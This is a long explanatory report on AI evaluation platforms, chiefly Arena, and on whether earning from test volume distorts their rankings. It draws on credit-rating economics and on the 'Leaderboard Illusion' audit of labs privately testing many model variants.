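# AI evaluation platforms whose operators profit from activity rather than accuracy

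## Which evaluation platforms earn from activity, and how?

AI evaluation platforms test AI models and publish the results, usually as rankings. Developers cite the rankings when they launch a product, and companies buying a model consult them before choosing. Some of the best-known platforms are businesses whose income often grows with the number of tests customers order or the amount of data they buy. This is activity revenue, which rises with use of the platform whether or not the published results are right.

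An evaluation is any organised attempt to find out how well a model does something. A benchmark is a repeatable evaluation with a supply of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard ranks models by score. The operator is the organisation that runs a platform and publishes its results, and a model provider is a company or group whose model is being tested. An operator has a conflict of interest when it owes its readers an impartial result but also has a financial stake in how the testing goes. An operator with a conflict of interest can still report honestly.

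*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by where their tasks come from and what counts as a good answer. GSM-8K, a set of mathematics problems, is fixed and has right answers. The weekly programming contests on Codeforces also have right answers, but the problems are new each time. Other benchmarks have no answer key and go by which reply people prefer. Fixed tests with right answers are the most common because they are cheap and easy to repeat, but their questions can leak into later models' training data. They are also poorly suited to open-ended requests, such as help with a difficult letter, where no single answer is correct.

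### Three kinds of platform

A crowd-vote arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The largest opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and has been called Arena since 2026. Its visitors supply both the questions and the votes. Arena chooses not to pay them because payment would attract people who vote for the money and would spoil the ranking, according to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of an interview with the company's chief executive. Visitors get free use of the models, often before general release, and Felicis, a venture capital firm that has invested in Arena, says this is why they come. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, opened its own vote-based ranking in September 2025. Its contributors were also unpaid and saw free access to expensive models as a perk, a product manager said in Bloomberg's *Scale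 Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

Commercial benchmark publishers do the testing themselves. One of them, Artificial Analysis, tests models' intelligence, price and speed, and the company-research firm Sacra considers it Arena's clearest rival for model buyers' attention. Scale AI also has such a business, the SEAL leaderboards, which rely on experts. In *LMArena*, a profile for the investment research group Contrary Research, Zhang describes SEAL as a private service aimed at governments and large companies.

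Bounty and contest platforms recruit outsiders to find faults. HackerOne, for example, began with flaws in ordinary software. The company whose system is being tested sets the rules, funds the prizes and pays the platform to run the programme.

| Kind of platform | Who supplies the work | Who pays the operator | What the price follows | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-vote arena | Unpaid visitors | Model providers and other companies | The amount of testing a customer uses | Model providers, buyers of AI, the press |
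| Commercial benchmark publisher | The operator's staff and hired experts | Companies that want data or private tests | Subscriptions and commissioned work | Companies choosing a model |
| Bounty or contest platform | Outside researchers competing for rewards | The company whose system they attack | Programmes run and, on some platforms, rewards paid | That company, and anyone weighing its safety claims |

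Platforms of the same kind can have different business models. The French government has its own vote-collecting project, compar:IA, for French-language models, and the ministry has no evaluation contracts to sell. A commercial operator that offers its leaderboard for free needs revenue from someone other than readers, and the developers of the ranked models often have the strongest reason to pay.

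### From a vote to a score

A single comparison on Arena is called a battle. The site supplies no questions, so the visitor types a request of any kind. Arena sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can vote at once or keep talking to both models until one seems better. Chiang and colleagues described buttons for a tie and for "both are bad", in addition to a vote for either side. The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, describes the same sequence and adds that each vote brings in a new pair of models.

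Hiding the models' names makes votes more reliable, because a visitor who knows the brand may vote for the brand. According to its *FAQ*, Arena excludes from the ranking any vote cast after the names are visible. The original system also used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mentioned a model's name or maker. Some of the unnamed models are unreleased and appear under code names while their providers test them.

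Arena then turns millions of votes into one number per model. At first it used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. Chess players improve and decline, but a released model mostly stays the same, and the operator has the record of every battle. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the Berkeley group behind the site, therefore announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model one fixed strength. Arena calculates all the strengths together, using the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. The order of the votes doesn't affect the result, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss, and two models that have seldom met can still be compared through shared opponents.

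Arena shows some pairs of models far more often than others, because votes between closely matched models are the most informative. To keep this from biasing the scores, Chiang and colleagues gave less weight to battles between pairs that the site was more likely to show.

The resulting Arena score looks like a chess rating. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls the conversion purely cosmetic. Chatbot Arena's own code, which bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduced, uses a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1,000. On that scale the expected result of a battle depends only on the gap between two scores:

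P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

A 200-point lead means model A should win about 76% of the time. A 12-point lead, which may separate first place from second, gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.03)), or about 51.7%.

Measuring gaps that small takes many votes. If two models faced only each other and nobody declared a tie, it would take roughly 3,200 votes to shrink the usual 95% margin of error to the size of a 12-point lead. In January 2024, the average model on the site had about 8,000 votes, spread over dozens of opponents. Traffic therefore has scientific value, and Arena reasonably tells visitors that more votes make the leaderboard more reliable. However, the votes still measure only the preferences of the people who happened to turn up.

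### How Arena became a business

Students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in April 2023. It collected 4,700 usable votes in its first week, according to Arena's launch post, and about 240,000 by the following January. Zhang said volunteers, academic money and sponsors kept the site running. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave grants before the founders committed to starting a company, according to the podcast Latent Space.

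LMArena announced that it was becoming a company in April 2025. It promised that the leaderboard would never favor or disfavor any provider, and admitted "we haven't fully worked out the business model". A month later, when the site still had nothing to sell, the company had raised $100 million in a seed round led by a16z and the University of California's investment office. Zhang puts the valuation at $600 million.

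Arena launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations, in September 2025, nearly two and a half years after the first vote. The product's annualised revenue (recent income projected over a full year) reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Investors put $150 million into Arena in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and another $200 million in October at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

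Figures for the activity itself are less certain. Zhang counts 3.5 million votes as of September 2025. In January 2026 LMArena claimed 50 million since May 2025. In June 2026 The Next Web reported more than 10 million comparisons, and Sacra reported 82 million votes. These sources may be counting different things, but the gaps between them matter to anyone who treats vote totals as a sign of quality.

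### What is free, what is paid and what sets the price

Visitors can chat, vote and read the leaderboard for free, and researchers can access some of the data. Zhang reports a commitment to release up to 20% of the preference data, with the rest held back for commercial use.

Customers of AI Evaluations buy more detailed analysis of the same crowd's judgements. LMArena's launch post lists detailed evaluations, samples of the underlying feedback that customers can use to check the work, and contracts that commit the company to delivery dates. The buyers are model providers, other companies and developers. A model provider can test an unfinished version on real people's requests before release and use the results to improve it. That explains why Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply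 human labour for refining models. Much of the money therefore comes from budgets for building models, although the public ranking made Arena famous.

Arena earns more when its customers test more, though the details of its pricing are less certain. Angelopoulos has said that customers pay for consumption, so the $100 million is not subscription income that renews automatically. The only source for exactly what Arena charges for is Sacra, an outside analyst, which says the charge depends on the volume of battles, votes and prompts in a customer's evaluation campaigns. Arena's own launch post mentions only "flexible pricing" for nonprofit groups and providers of open models, and gives no unit or rate.

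An ordinary visitor's vote doesn't bring in money directly either. It costs money, because Arena pays outside model providers for many of the answers it shows, and Zhang says those costs rise in line with use. Arena benefits later, because a large crowd lets it finish a paid evaluation on time and makes the ranking famous enough that providers want to do well on it. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025), one of the seed investors, called this a flywheel in which more models attract more users, whose preferences attract more models.

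User activity is only an expense for a platform until somebody buys the results, as Yupp's closure shows. Yupp, a start-up that opened in June 2025 with $33 million from investors, also let people compare models for free, but it rewarded them with credits for their feedback. Its chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, said in the launch announcement that one person's opinion might be unreliable, but opinions from millions would give model builders a powerful signal (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Yupp drew more than 1.3 million users and some paying AI labs. It still never found enough demand for its product and announced its closure on 31 March 2026, according to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since weak demand was the stated cause, the closure is little evidence of whether paying voters spoils a ranking.

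Earning from activity is not evidence that a platform's results are wrong. Medical laboratories charge by the test, and that alone is no reason to doubt a blood count. Sacra argues that Arena's income depends on its neutrality, since its evaluation service would lose its value if labs came to see the rankings as pay-to-play. Zhang is more worried by the same facts, because Arena's easiest route to profit is to sell to the labs on its leaderboard, which could push it to favour its largest customers. They disagree about whether customers would notice a biased ranking, and whether those who benefited would have any reason to complain.

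## Why would income from activity make a measurement less accurate?

Sacra and Contrary's Zhang disagree about whether an operator would lose customers over a biased ranking. Economists have long studied much the same question about credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid for the grade, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Most of the theory that applies to AI leaderboards comes from that work, though some of it fits better than the rest.

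### Where a ranking can go wrong

Activity revenue could distort what an operator counts, which models it compares or which results it publishes.

A crowd-vote arena has to decide which votes to discard as careless or fraudulent, and a benchmark publisher has to decide which questions to include and how to weight them. An arena operator that sells votes or advertises its vote total has less to sell or advertise each time it discards one. The operator can produce a less accurate ranking without falsifying anything if it is slow to tighten its filter.

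Providers decide which models to enter in an arena, and their choices can affect its accuracy. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) treats an arena as many overlapping leaderboards, such as one for open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download), and assumes that a provider gains from ranking first on each one it cares about. Under that assumption, a provider has reason to submit a weak model that cannot win overall but might win a narrower category. An operator that charges per test has no financial reason to object, even if the extra entries leave fewer votes for each model.

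Accurate results can still mislead if readers see only some of them. In private testing, providers try out unreleased models under code names, and only the provider sees the results. Providers can then practice selective disclosure, publishing some results and withholding others after seeing them.

Outsiders can detect some of these distortions more easily than others. Anyone with the published votes can recalculate the scores and find any that were altered. But they can't tell from those votes which other votes the operator discarded, or whether any tests were kept private.

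### Who pays, and for what

Income from volume and income from the rated party often coincide, but either can occur without the other. A free leaderboard funded by advertising earns from volume, and no rated company pays it. A flat yearly membership fee for AI labs would come from the rated party but wouldn't grow with use. Arena's paid evaluations combine the two. Income from volume alone gives an operator a reason to want more votes and more models but not any particular winner, whereas money from the rated companies can give it a reason to care who wins.

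How the rated company pays also matters, as Wang and Xu (2015), in *Race to the Top*, showed with a model of credit ratings. A company selling a security asks several agencies for a provisional rating. It pays each of them an information fee for doing the work, and pays a publication fee only to the agency with the highest rating, which it then publishes. Later the security's true return becomes known, and the winning agency loses reputation in proportion to its error:

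winner's payoff = information fee + publication fee − research cost − |rating − true return|

loser's payoff = information fee − research cost

An agency collects the information fee whatever it reports, so that fee doesn't affect its report. But the larger the publication fee, the more agencies exaggerate, and extra competitors make this worse because each agency has to outbid the others. Wang and Xu's formula implies that with very many agencies, the exaggeration approaches the full value of the publication fee, and the winner's loss of reputation offsets what it earned. If a third party pays instead, every agency reports truthfully.

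If Sacra is right that Arena charges by volume, its price looks more like the information fee, because a lab pays the same for a thousand battles whether its model wins or loses them. However, Wang and Xu's game ends after one rating, while a real lab can decide every few months whether to buy more. If disappointed labs bought less, even a price that doesn't depend on results would start to work like a publication fee. That may not happen, because flattering results wouldn't help a lab that buys private tests to improve a model.

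### Bias when everyone is honest

A published rating can be too high on average even if every rater is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows how, using a model in which agencies honestly report findings that contain some random error and the client chooses which to publish. Economists call it ratings shopping when a client seeks several ratings and uses only the most favourable.

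Suppose two agencies independently rate the same bond, and each is equally likely to rate it 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The client publishes the higher rating. That rating is 10 points too low only if both agencies rate the bond too low, which happens one time in four. The other three times, it is 10 points too high. The published rating is therefore 5 points too high on average, even though neither agency is biased. If the errors were 2 points instead of 10, it would be only 1 point too high on average.

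This kind of bias arises only when ratings are noisy enough to differ, so Skreta and Veldkamp expected more of it for complicated assets. Readers must also take the published figure at face value. A reader who knew that the client had asked two agencies and published the higher answer could correct for the bias by subtracting 5 points. Both conditions are plausible on a crowd-vote arena, where scores carry sampling error and readers may not know how many versions of a model a provider tested. Testing N variants and releasing only the one that scored highest, known as best-of-N, can produce the same kind of bias even with a single honest operator. Income matters here only because it gives the operator a reason to sell the extra tests.

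An honest operator can also neglect accuracy when its income depends on activity. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom studied workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable duties draw effort away from the others. A teacher who earns a bonus for test scores, for example, will spend less time on whatever the test leaves out, and a fixed salary may work better. An evaluation platform can easily charge for completed battles and prompt delivery, but would find it much harder to charge for finding fake votes or checking whether the voters resemble the people who will use the model.

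Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, predict too little spending on accuracy for a different reason. An accurate benchmark helps researchers, regulators and companies that never pay for it, so its producer collects only a fraction, α, of the value it creates. A producer that maximises profit keeps improving the benchmark until:

α × public value of the next improvement = cost of the next improvement

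If α were 0.2, the producer would stop when another dollar of work would still bring the public five dollars of benefit. Esposito and Zhang expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because only questions near the limit of the best models' abilities can still distinguish between them, and few experts can write such questions. An operator that sold subscriptions to readers would face the same problem, so activity revenue isn't the cause. But it would make the problem worse if paid testing took staff and money away from quality control.

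### When shading the results would pay

An operator that deliberately shades its results takes a risk, because someone may find out. The most obvious form is catering, in which a rater shades its judgement towards what a paying client wants. A simple model says that it pays to shade when

G > p × L

where G is the extra income from shading, p is the chance of detection and L is the future profit that the operator would lose.

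Suppose an operator makes a profit of 100 a year and values money a year from now at 90% of money today (a discount factor of 0.9). Its future profits are then worth 90 + 81 + 72.9 and so on, which adds up to 900. Suppose also that it can make an extra 60 by shading its results once, but that detection would end the business. Shading is profitable at a 5% chance of detection, where the expected loss is 45, but not at a 10% chance, where the expected loss is 90. The break-even point is 60/900, or about 6.7%, and it is the same if the operator shades every year. However, an operator that ran a 5% risk every year would have about a 40% chance of being detected within ten years.

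The result depends heavily on the operator's expectations. If it expects profits to grow by 5% a year, the future is worth about 1,720. A 5% chance of detection then means an expected loss of about 86, which outweighs the extra 60 from shading. If instead profits are flat and the operator's discount factor is only 0.8, perhaps because it doubts it will survive for long, the future is worth just 400, and shading pays even at a 10% chance of detection. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro make the value of a rating agency's reputation depend on fee income, default risk and expectations. All of these change over time, so a company that profited from staying honest last year may not do so this year.

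So far the model assumes that customers leave once they learn of the shading. If detection cost the operator only a third of its future profits, L would fall from 900 to 300, and shading for an extra 60 would be profitable whenever the chance of detection was below 20%.

AI customers have some reason to stay. Branford and Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that benchmarks don't appear to have become less important as awareness of their flaws has grown, partly because nobody has a better alternative. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists, seven of whom knew about benchmark gaming. Researchers are still expected to compare their work with the top-ranked models when they publish, so one who distrusts a leaderboard can't easily ignore it. But eight interviews are not many, and these are flaws of benchmarks in general, whereas if a single operator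 were caught cheating, its customers could move to another.

### Why reputation may not be enough

Rating agencies blamed for their part in the 2007–2008 financial crisis replied that deliberately lax ratings would have been too dangerous for their reputations. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested that defence in *Rating the raters*, using a model of a single agency whose reputation depends on its record. They found that the agency has less reason to be truthful when more of its business comes from complex products, and that it may go through cycles, reporting accurately to build trust and then using that trust to sell inflated ratings. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an agency will stay accurate, because an agency that is still building trust would have one too.

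Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model a rating agency whose clients see a proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it. The agency receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad. Some investors allow for the agency's motives, while others take the rating at face value. The agency is more likely to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting and when it has less reputation to lose, and Bolton and colleagues expect both in a boom. It is also more likely to inflate ratings for clients that bring repeat business or larger deals. AI leaderboards probably have trusting readers too. *The Trust Paradox* warns that people outside language research may choose models from rankings without the expertise to judge how the rankings were made.

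Competition between rating agencies doesn't necessarily help. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a client with two agencies to choose from has two chances of a good rating, and the market often works less well than with one agency. In *Credit Rating and Competition*, Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010) also found that competition makes agencies more likely to inflate ratings.

When Wang and Xu allowed agencies to publish ratings whether or not the client selected them, more competition led to less inflation. An exaggerated rating was then certain to hurt the agency's reputation, while each new rival reduced its chance of winning the publication fee. Unrequested ratings are extremely rare for bonds but routine in AI, because Artificial Analysis or anyone else with access to a released model can test it. This is a strong reason not to assume that competition among AI evaluators will have the bad effects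 found when clients choose which ratings are published. That reason doesn't apply to unreleased models, which outsiders can test only if the provider lets them.

### What models of AI evaluation add

Esposito and Zhang also consider how a model provider might influence the benchmark itself. Each question has a weight, which the provider can spend effort to change:

new weight = original weight + λ × influence effort × a

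Here *a* indicates whether the question favours the provider's strengths, and λ measures how open the benchmark's design is to influence. The provider can also spend money on improving its model or on tuning it to the benchmark, which is the same problem Holmström and Milgrom described. According to the paper's capture proposition, influence becomes more rewarding as λ rises and as more depends on the score, such as market access or a regulator's approval. Esposito and Zhang think the selection of what to test may matter more in practice than changes to numerical weights. A benchmark's producer can favour a provider by choosing which abilities to test, which failures to leave out and which questions to retire.

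The proposition follows almost directly from the assumptions. It identifies a motive but doesn't show how often anyone acts on it. Esposito and Zhang also take λ as given, so their model doesn't show whether an operator becomes easier to influence when it sells services to providers, which is a natural but separate assumption.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six fictional providers compete for 51 groups of consumers over 40 monthly rounds. The simulation also includes an evaluator, a regulator, funders and the media. Each provider has hidden abilities in six areas, including reasoning, coding and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of those abilities plus noise. Consumers' satisfaction depends on the same abilities, but weighted by what each group needs. Language models make decisions for the providers, regulator and funders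 in some runs, and fixed rules do so in others. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each provider's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs most resemble what the benchmark tests.

Their main experiment tested private holdouts, which are questions an evaluator keeps secret so that providers can't train on them. In the language-model runs, switching from fully public to fully private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning). It widened on those three because the simulation's private questions weight the six abilities slightly differently from the public ones. For example, the clinical benchmark mostly tests knowledge, but its private version gives more credit for reasoning, where providers are already strong, so scores rose without any gain for consumers.

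Dave and colleagues set the private weights by hand and didn't test whether any real benchmark has this property. The results also depend on other choices in the simulation. When they started the rule-based runs with a different set of benchmarks, the gap never widened on clinical or legal reasoning. When they counted only consumers who care most about safety, 4 of the 13 results changed direction. They present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict real markets. One is that secret questions, a common remedy for gaming, can backfire if they measure something slightly different from the public ones.

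In an appendix, the setup is closer to activity revenue because the evaluator is a company that charges for each submission. Providers can submit up to ten times a round and benefit from their best result, and those that pay get early information about new benchmarks. The gap widened slightly in both language-model runs, but two runs are too few to establish an effect. Dave and colleagues also introduced the fees, repeated submissions and early access together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It doesn't test catering either, since the simulated evaluator never skews a score.

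### When neutrality is worth more than the extra sale

The best argument in the operators' defence is Sacra's argument that Arena sells neutrality. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) used a formal model to make a similar case for credit ratings, arguing that ratings have value whoever pays for them and that agencies keep them sound to protect their own reputations. They thought regulators did more harm by building ratings into financial rules, and they called much of the worry about issuers paying for ratings "a distraction". The paper discloses that Cooley had been on the board of managers of a Standard & Poor's company and was a consultant to it, which is a reason to look closely at the argument's assumptions. The model assumes that a rating agency's research completely reveals a borrower's type, but an arena's votes are far from completely revealing an AI model's quality. Even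 in Cole and Cooley's model, one distortion remains, because a client that buys a rating doesn't have to reveal it.

In the simple model above, the neutrality argument is the claim that p × L is large. That is believable for a doctored score on a released model, which rivals can retest, and for an operator with many customers who could easily go elsewhere. It is less believable for an operator that depends on a few large labs, or when no later event shows who was right. A bond rating can be checked against whether the bond defaults, but no similar event will settle whether people prefer one chatbot's answers 51.7% of the time.

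Selling private tests can make a leaderboard less accurate even when the operator is honest and neutral. Suppose an operator sells a lab private tests of ten variants of a model, reports every result accurately and lets the lab release only the top scorer. If the operator publishes the winning score without a fresh test, the leaderboard will probably overrate that lab's model.

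## What did the audit of Chatbot Arena find, and how far does the operator's reply hold?

AI labs were already testing many private variants of their models on Chatbot Arena before its operator had anything to sell. The main evidence is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which audited the site's records from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena's paid evaluations began in September 2025, so the audit can't show that revenue from activity distorted the ranking. It does document the practices Arena had in place when it started charging, and gives some idea of how much they could change a score.

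The team combined records of about 2 million battles with snapshots of the leaderboard covering 243 models from 42 providers. Arena appears to remove private tests from the battle data it releases, so the team also collected 5,864 battles by running a script on the site between January and March 2025. The script asked both models who they were, then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes shouldn't have affected the ranking.

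Several of the paper's authors, including all three corresponding authors, work for Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks. Another works at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the site. Singh and colleagues disclose that the study grew out of a complaint about Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse, which seemed to appear in few battles. They asked Arena why in November 2024, and in the conversations that followed they learned that some providers were testing several variants in private. Cohere would gain from most of the changes the paper recommends, and Arena had its reputation to defend, so the numbers on both sides need checking.

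### Twenty-seven private variants

The team counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the main site in the run-up to the company's Llama 4 release in April 2025, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. On the main site, it counted 10 from Google and one each from small companies such as Reka. It found none from academic labs.

The count relies on the models' own answers about their identity, which are shaky evidence. Nvidia's entries, built on Llama, named both Nvidia and Meta. Arena's own experimental entries answered that they were ChatGPT or a Google model, and the team had to reassign them by hand. Two of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from a single reply each. But about half of the 27 named Meta or its Llama models more than 20 times, and Arena didn't dispute the total in its point-by-point reply.

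The team never saw the private variants' scores, so it could show that Meta had the opportunity to release its highest scorer, but not that Meta did so. There is also some circumstantial evidence about other labs. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a new Google model took first place the next day. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a lab could retake first place so quickly without testing several variants at once.

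"The Leaderboard Illusion" called Arena's testing of unreleased models undisclosed and preferential. Arena rejected both descriptions. It said its testing policy had been public since 1 March 2024 and any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Large labs submitted more, according to Arena, because they developed more models.

Arena is only partly right about disclosure. In the same reply, it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not. A provider could have learned from the existing policy that private testing existed without realising that a competitor might be testing 27 models that way.

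As evidence of equal treatment, Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. However, Cohere had never tested privately before this study, and it started only after it asked and learned about the practice. The nine tests are good evidence that a smaller company could test privately if it asked, but they are little evidence of whether other small companies knew they could ask. Singh and colleagues inferred from who was testing that only some knew, and they report no case of Arena turning a provider away.

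### How much luck is in the winning score?

Arena first responded on X that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases, which stops providers from simply reporting their highest test score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because it did not address the problem that interested him most. The rule does stop a lab from advertising one variant's score and releasing another. But a lab can follow the rule and still get its highest score published by looking at all its scores and then releasing the top variant.

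That score could include some luck from the test. Arena used to list a pre-tested model once the model had received 2,000 votes since testing began, so the votes a lab used to choose its winner also counted toward the winner's public score.

The size of the luck is easy to estimate. Against evenly matched opponents every battle is like a coin toss, and the standard error of a rating (its typical sampling error) is

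standard error ≈ 347 / √votes

The standard error is 2/√votes on the natural scale of the Bradley–Terry model. One unit on that scale equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Arena points, so the standard error in Arena points is about 347/√votes. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points.

Suppose a lab submits 50 copies of the same model and each gets 3,000 votes. The highest of the 50 scores will on average be 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so the top copy will look about 14 points better than it is. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for this case, using an approximation that overestimates when there are this few copies. Arena ran its own simulation and reported about 11 points. The differences between these figures hardly matter, because even a 14-point lead means winning only 52% of battles.

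Arena added that this bias quickly goes to zero because new votes keep coming in after launch. The bias does shrink, but how fast depends on whether Arena keeps the test votes. If it pools them with the new ones, 3,000 new votes only halve the error, from 14 points to 7, and it takes 27,000 to reduce it to about 1.4. If Arena dropped the test votes at launch, there would be no selection error from then on.

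Arena also planned to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A lab that tested exactly 10 identical copies of a model, with 2,000 votes each, could expect the highest score to be about 12 points too high by chance, and that score would get no label.

In March 2025 Cohere tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points either way, and four other models sat between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary statistical noise. Margins that wide imply roughly 1,000 votes per copy, and with that many votes two identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. Arena also complained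 that the paper had left out the intervals, and the revised version of May 2025 includes them.

But the team's argument holds even if the two copies are equally good. A lab that can choose between scores of 1052 and 1069 will publish 1069, and its model moves past four competitors without any improvement.

### When the variants really differ

Near the end of development, labs tend to have several candidate models, each better at some things than others, and have to pick one, so the models they test aren't usually identical copies.

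Cohere's second trial was closer to this. It used two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly ahead on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 (+29/−25) and 1059 (+18/−23), with nine models in between. The intervals overlap slightly, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. However, the paper describes these as the extremes of the scores the two versions obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

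The team used a simulation to estimate the effect for larger numbers of variants, and Arena criticized this part most strongly. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, describes the original claim as a gain of 100 points from testing 20 models. According to the note, the simulation took the highest of a number of random draws from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley–Terry model, and the result depended entirely on how wide a curve the team had chosen.

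The revised preprint describes a different method, which generates sample battles and fits Bradley–Terry scores to them. It reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box in the same version still gives about 100 points for just 10. Both can't be right, because testing fewer variants can't produce a larger expected gain, and the 100 looks like a leftover from the first version. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* later went to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, neither the abstract nor Singh and colleagues' slides gave a figure for the gain. It would be a mistake to quote either number as a measurement from the audit.

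Arena's own simulation also depends on how much the variants' true scores are assumed to differ. It made all the submissions identical, so their scores could differ only by luck. *Feedback on Figure 7* acknowledges that real variants have different true scores but says this "is not a problem", since helping to select the best model is part of a benchmark's job.

The two positions fit into one calculation. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation, or spread, of their own, then

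observed spread = √(true spread² + standard error²)

average gain = c × observed spread

lasting part of the gain = average gain × (true spread² / observed spread²)

where c depends only on the number of variants and is about 2 for 27 of them. Take 27 variants with a true spread of 15 points and 3,000 votes each. The observed spread is 16.3 points, and the top scorer will appear about 33 points better than the average variant. About 28 of those points are a real difference that more votes will confirm, and the other 5 are luck.

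| Variants tested, 3,000 votes each | Gain if all are identical (luck only) | Gain if the true spread is 15 points | Part of that gain that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 21 |
| 27 | 13 | 33 | 28 |
| 50 | 14 | 37 | 31 |

The true spread of 15 points is an assumption. The audit has no figure for the spread among any large lab's variants, and the size of the gain, which is in dispute, depends on it. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require a true spread of about 26, which is possible. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require about 65, and a lab's best and worst candidates would then typically be 200 points apart. That is hard to believe of models that were all serious contenders for the same release.

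A model with a 28-point lead wins 54% of battles, an edge few users would notice. That lead could still move it up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of matches, if they are chosen for their effect on the ranking, can change which model comes first.

The lasting part doesn't distort the model's own score, because Arena's voters really do prefer that variant. But it can distort comparisons between labs. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly weaker on average, and let only the weaker family's lab test several variants and release the best. The weaker family came out ahead. The other lab may well have had an equally good candidate but released a different one, because it couldn't know which one voters would prefer. If every lab tested equally, most of this advantage would cancel out, so it matters a great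 deal who knew about private testing.

The surviving variant has been selected for its appeal to the people who vote on Arena. No number of new votes can establish whether it is also the better model for other purposes.

### The Llama 4 model that nobody could download

Arena defends private testing by saying that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. This defense holds only if people can use the model that was ranked. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared in second place on the leaderboard, but Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, not the one it released. Users who tried the released version were puzzled that it didn't seem that good. Willison wrote that Arena issued a "pseudo-apology" for letting this happen.

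The calculation above doesn't cover this case. Luck affects a score less as votes come in, and if a variant scores higher because it is better than its siblings, customers get that better model. Here, each new vote made the score more precise for a model that customers couldn't get. The only remedy was to run separate battles for the released version.

The episode is also hard to reconcile with Arena's statement that it had only ever published results for publicly available models. Whatever its written policy was, Arena evidently had no check that caught the mismatch before the score was published. Singh and colleagues warn that the problem is general, because nothing guarantees that providers serve paying customers the same model that appears on the leaderboard. Maverick is the best-documented failure in the dispute, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on simulation.

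### Which models do visitors see?

The audit team also objected that some providers' models appeared in battles far more often than others. Using its own sample, the team calculated the share of a day's battles that included each model, then took each provider's highest figure. This was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta. Reka's was 3.3%, and the Allen Institute's was about the same.

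These are single-day peaks from small samples. Google's comes from 52 of the 152 battles collected on 31 January 2025, and OpenAI's from 34 of 100 on 28 February. The OpenAI model was a preview of GPT-4.5 dated the day before, and Arena's policy gives new models extra exposure. Google also had 25 public and private models in the sample, so it had many more chances than Reka to record one high day. Picking the highest of many noisy daily figures exaggerates the result, just as picking the highest of many noisy scores does. Even so, neither noise nor a launch-day boost is likely to explain all of a tenfold difference.

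Arena didn't deny the imbalance. It said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, "to improve the user experience", and that the biggest labs often have several of the best. It also said its published policy describes this.

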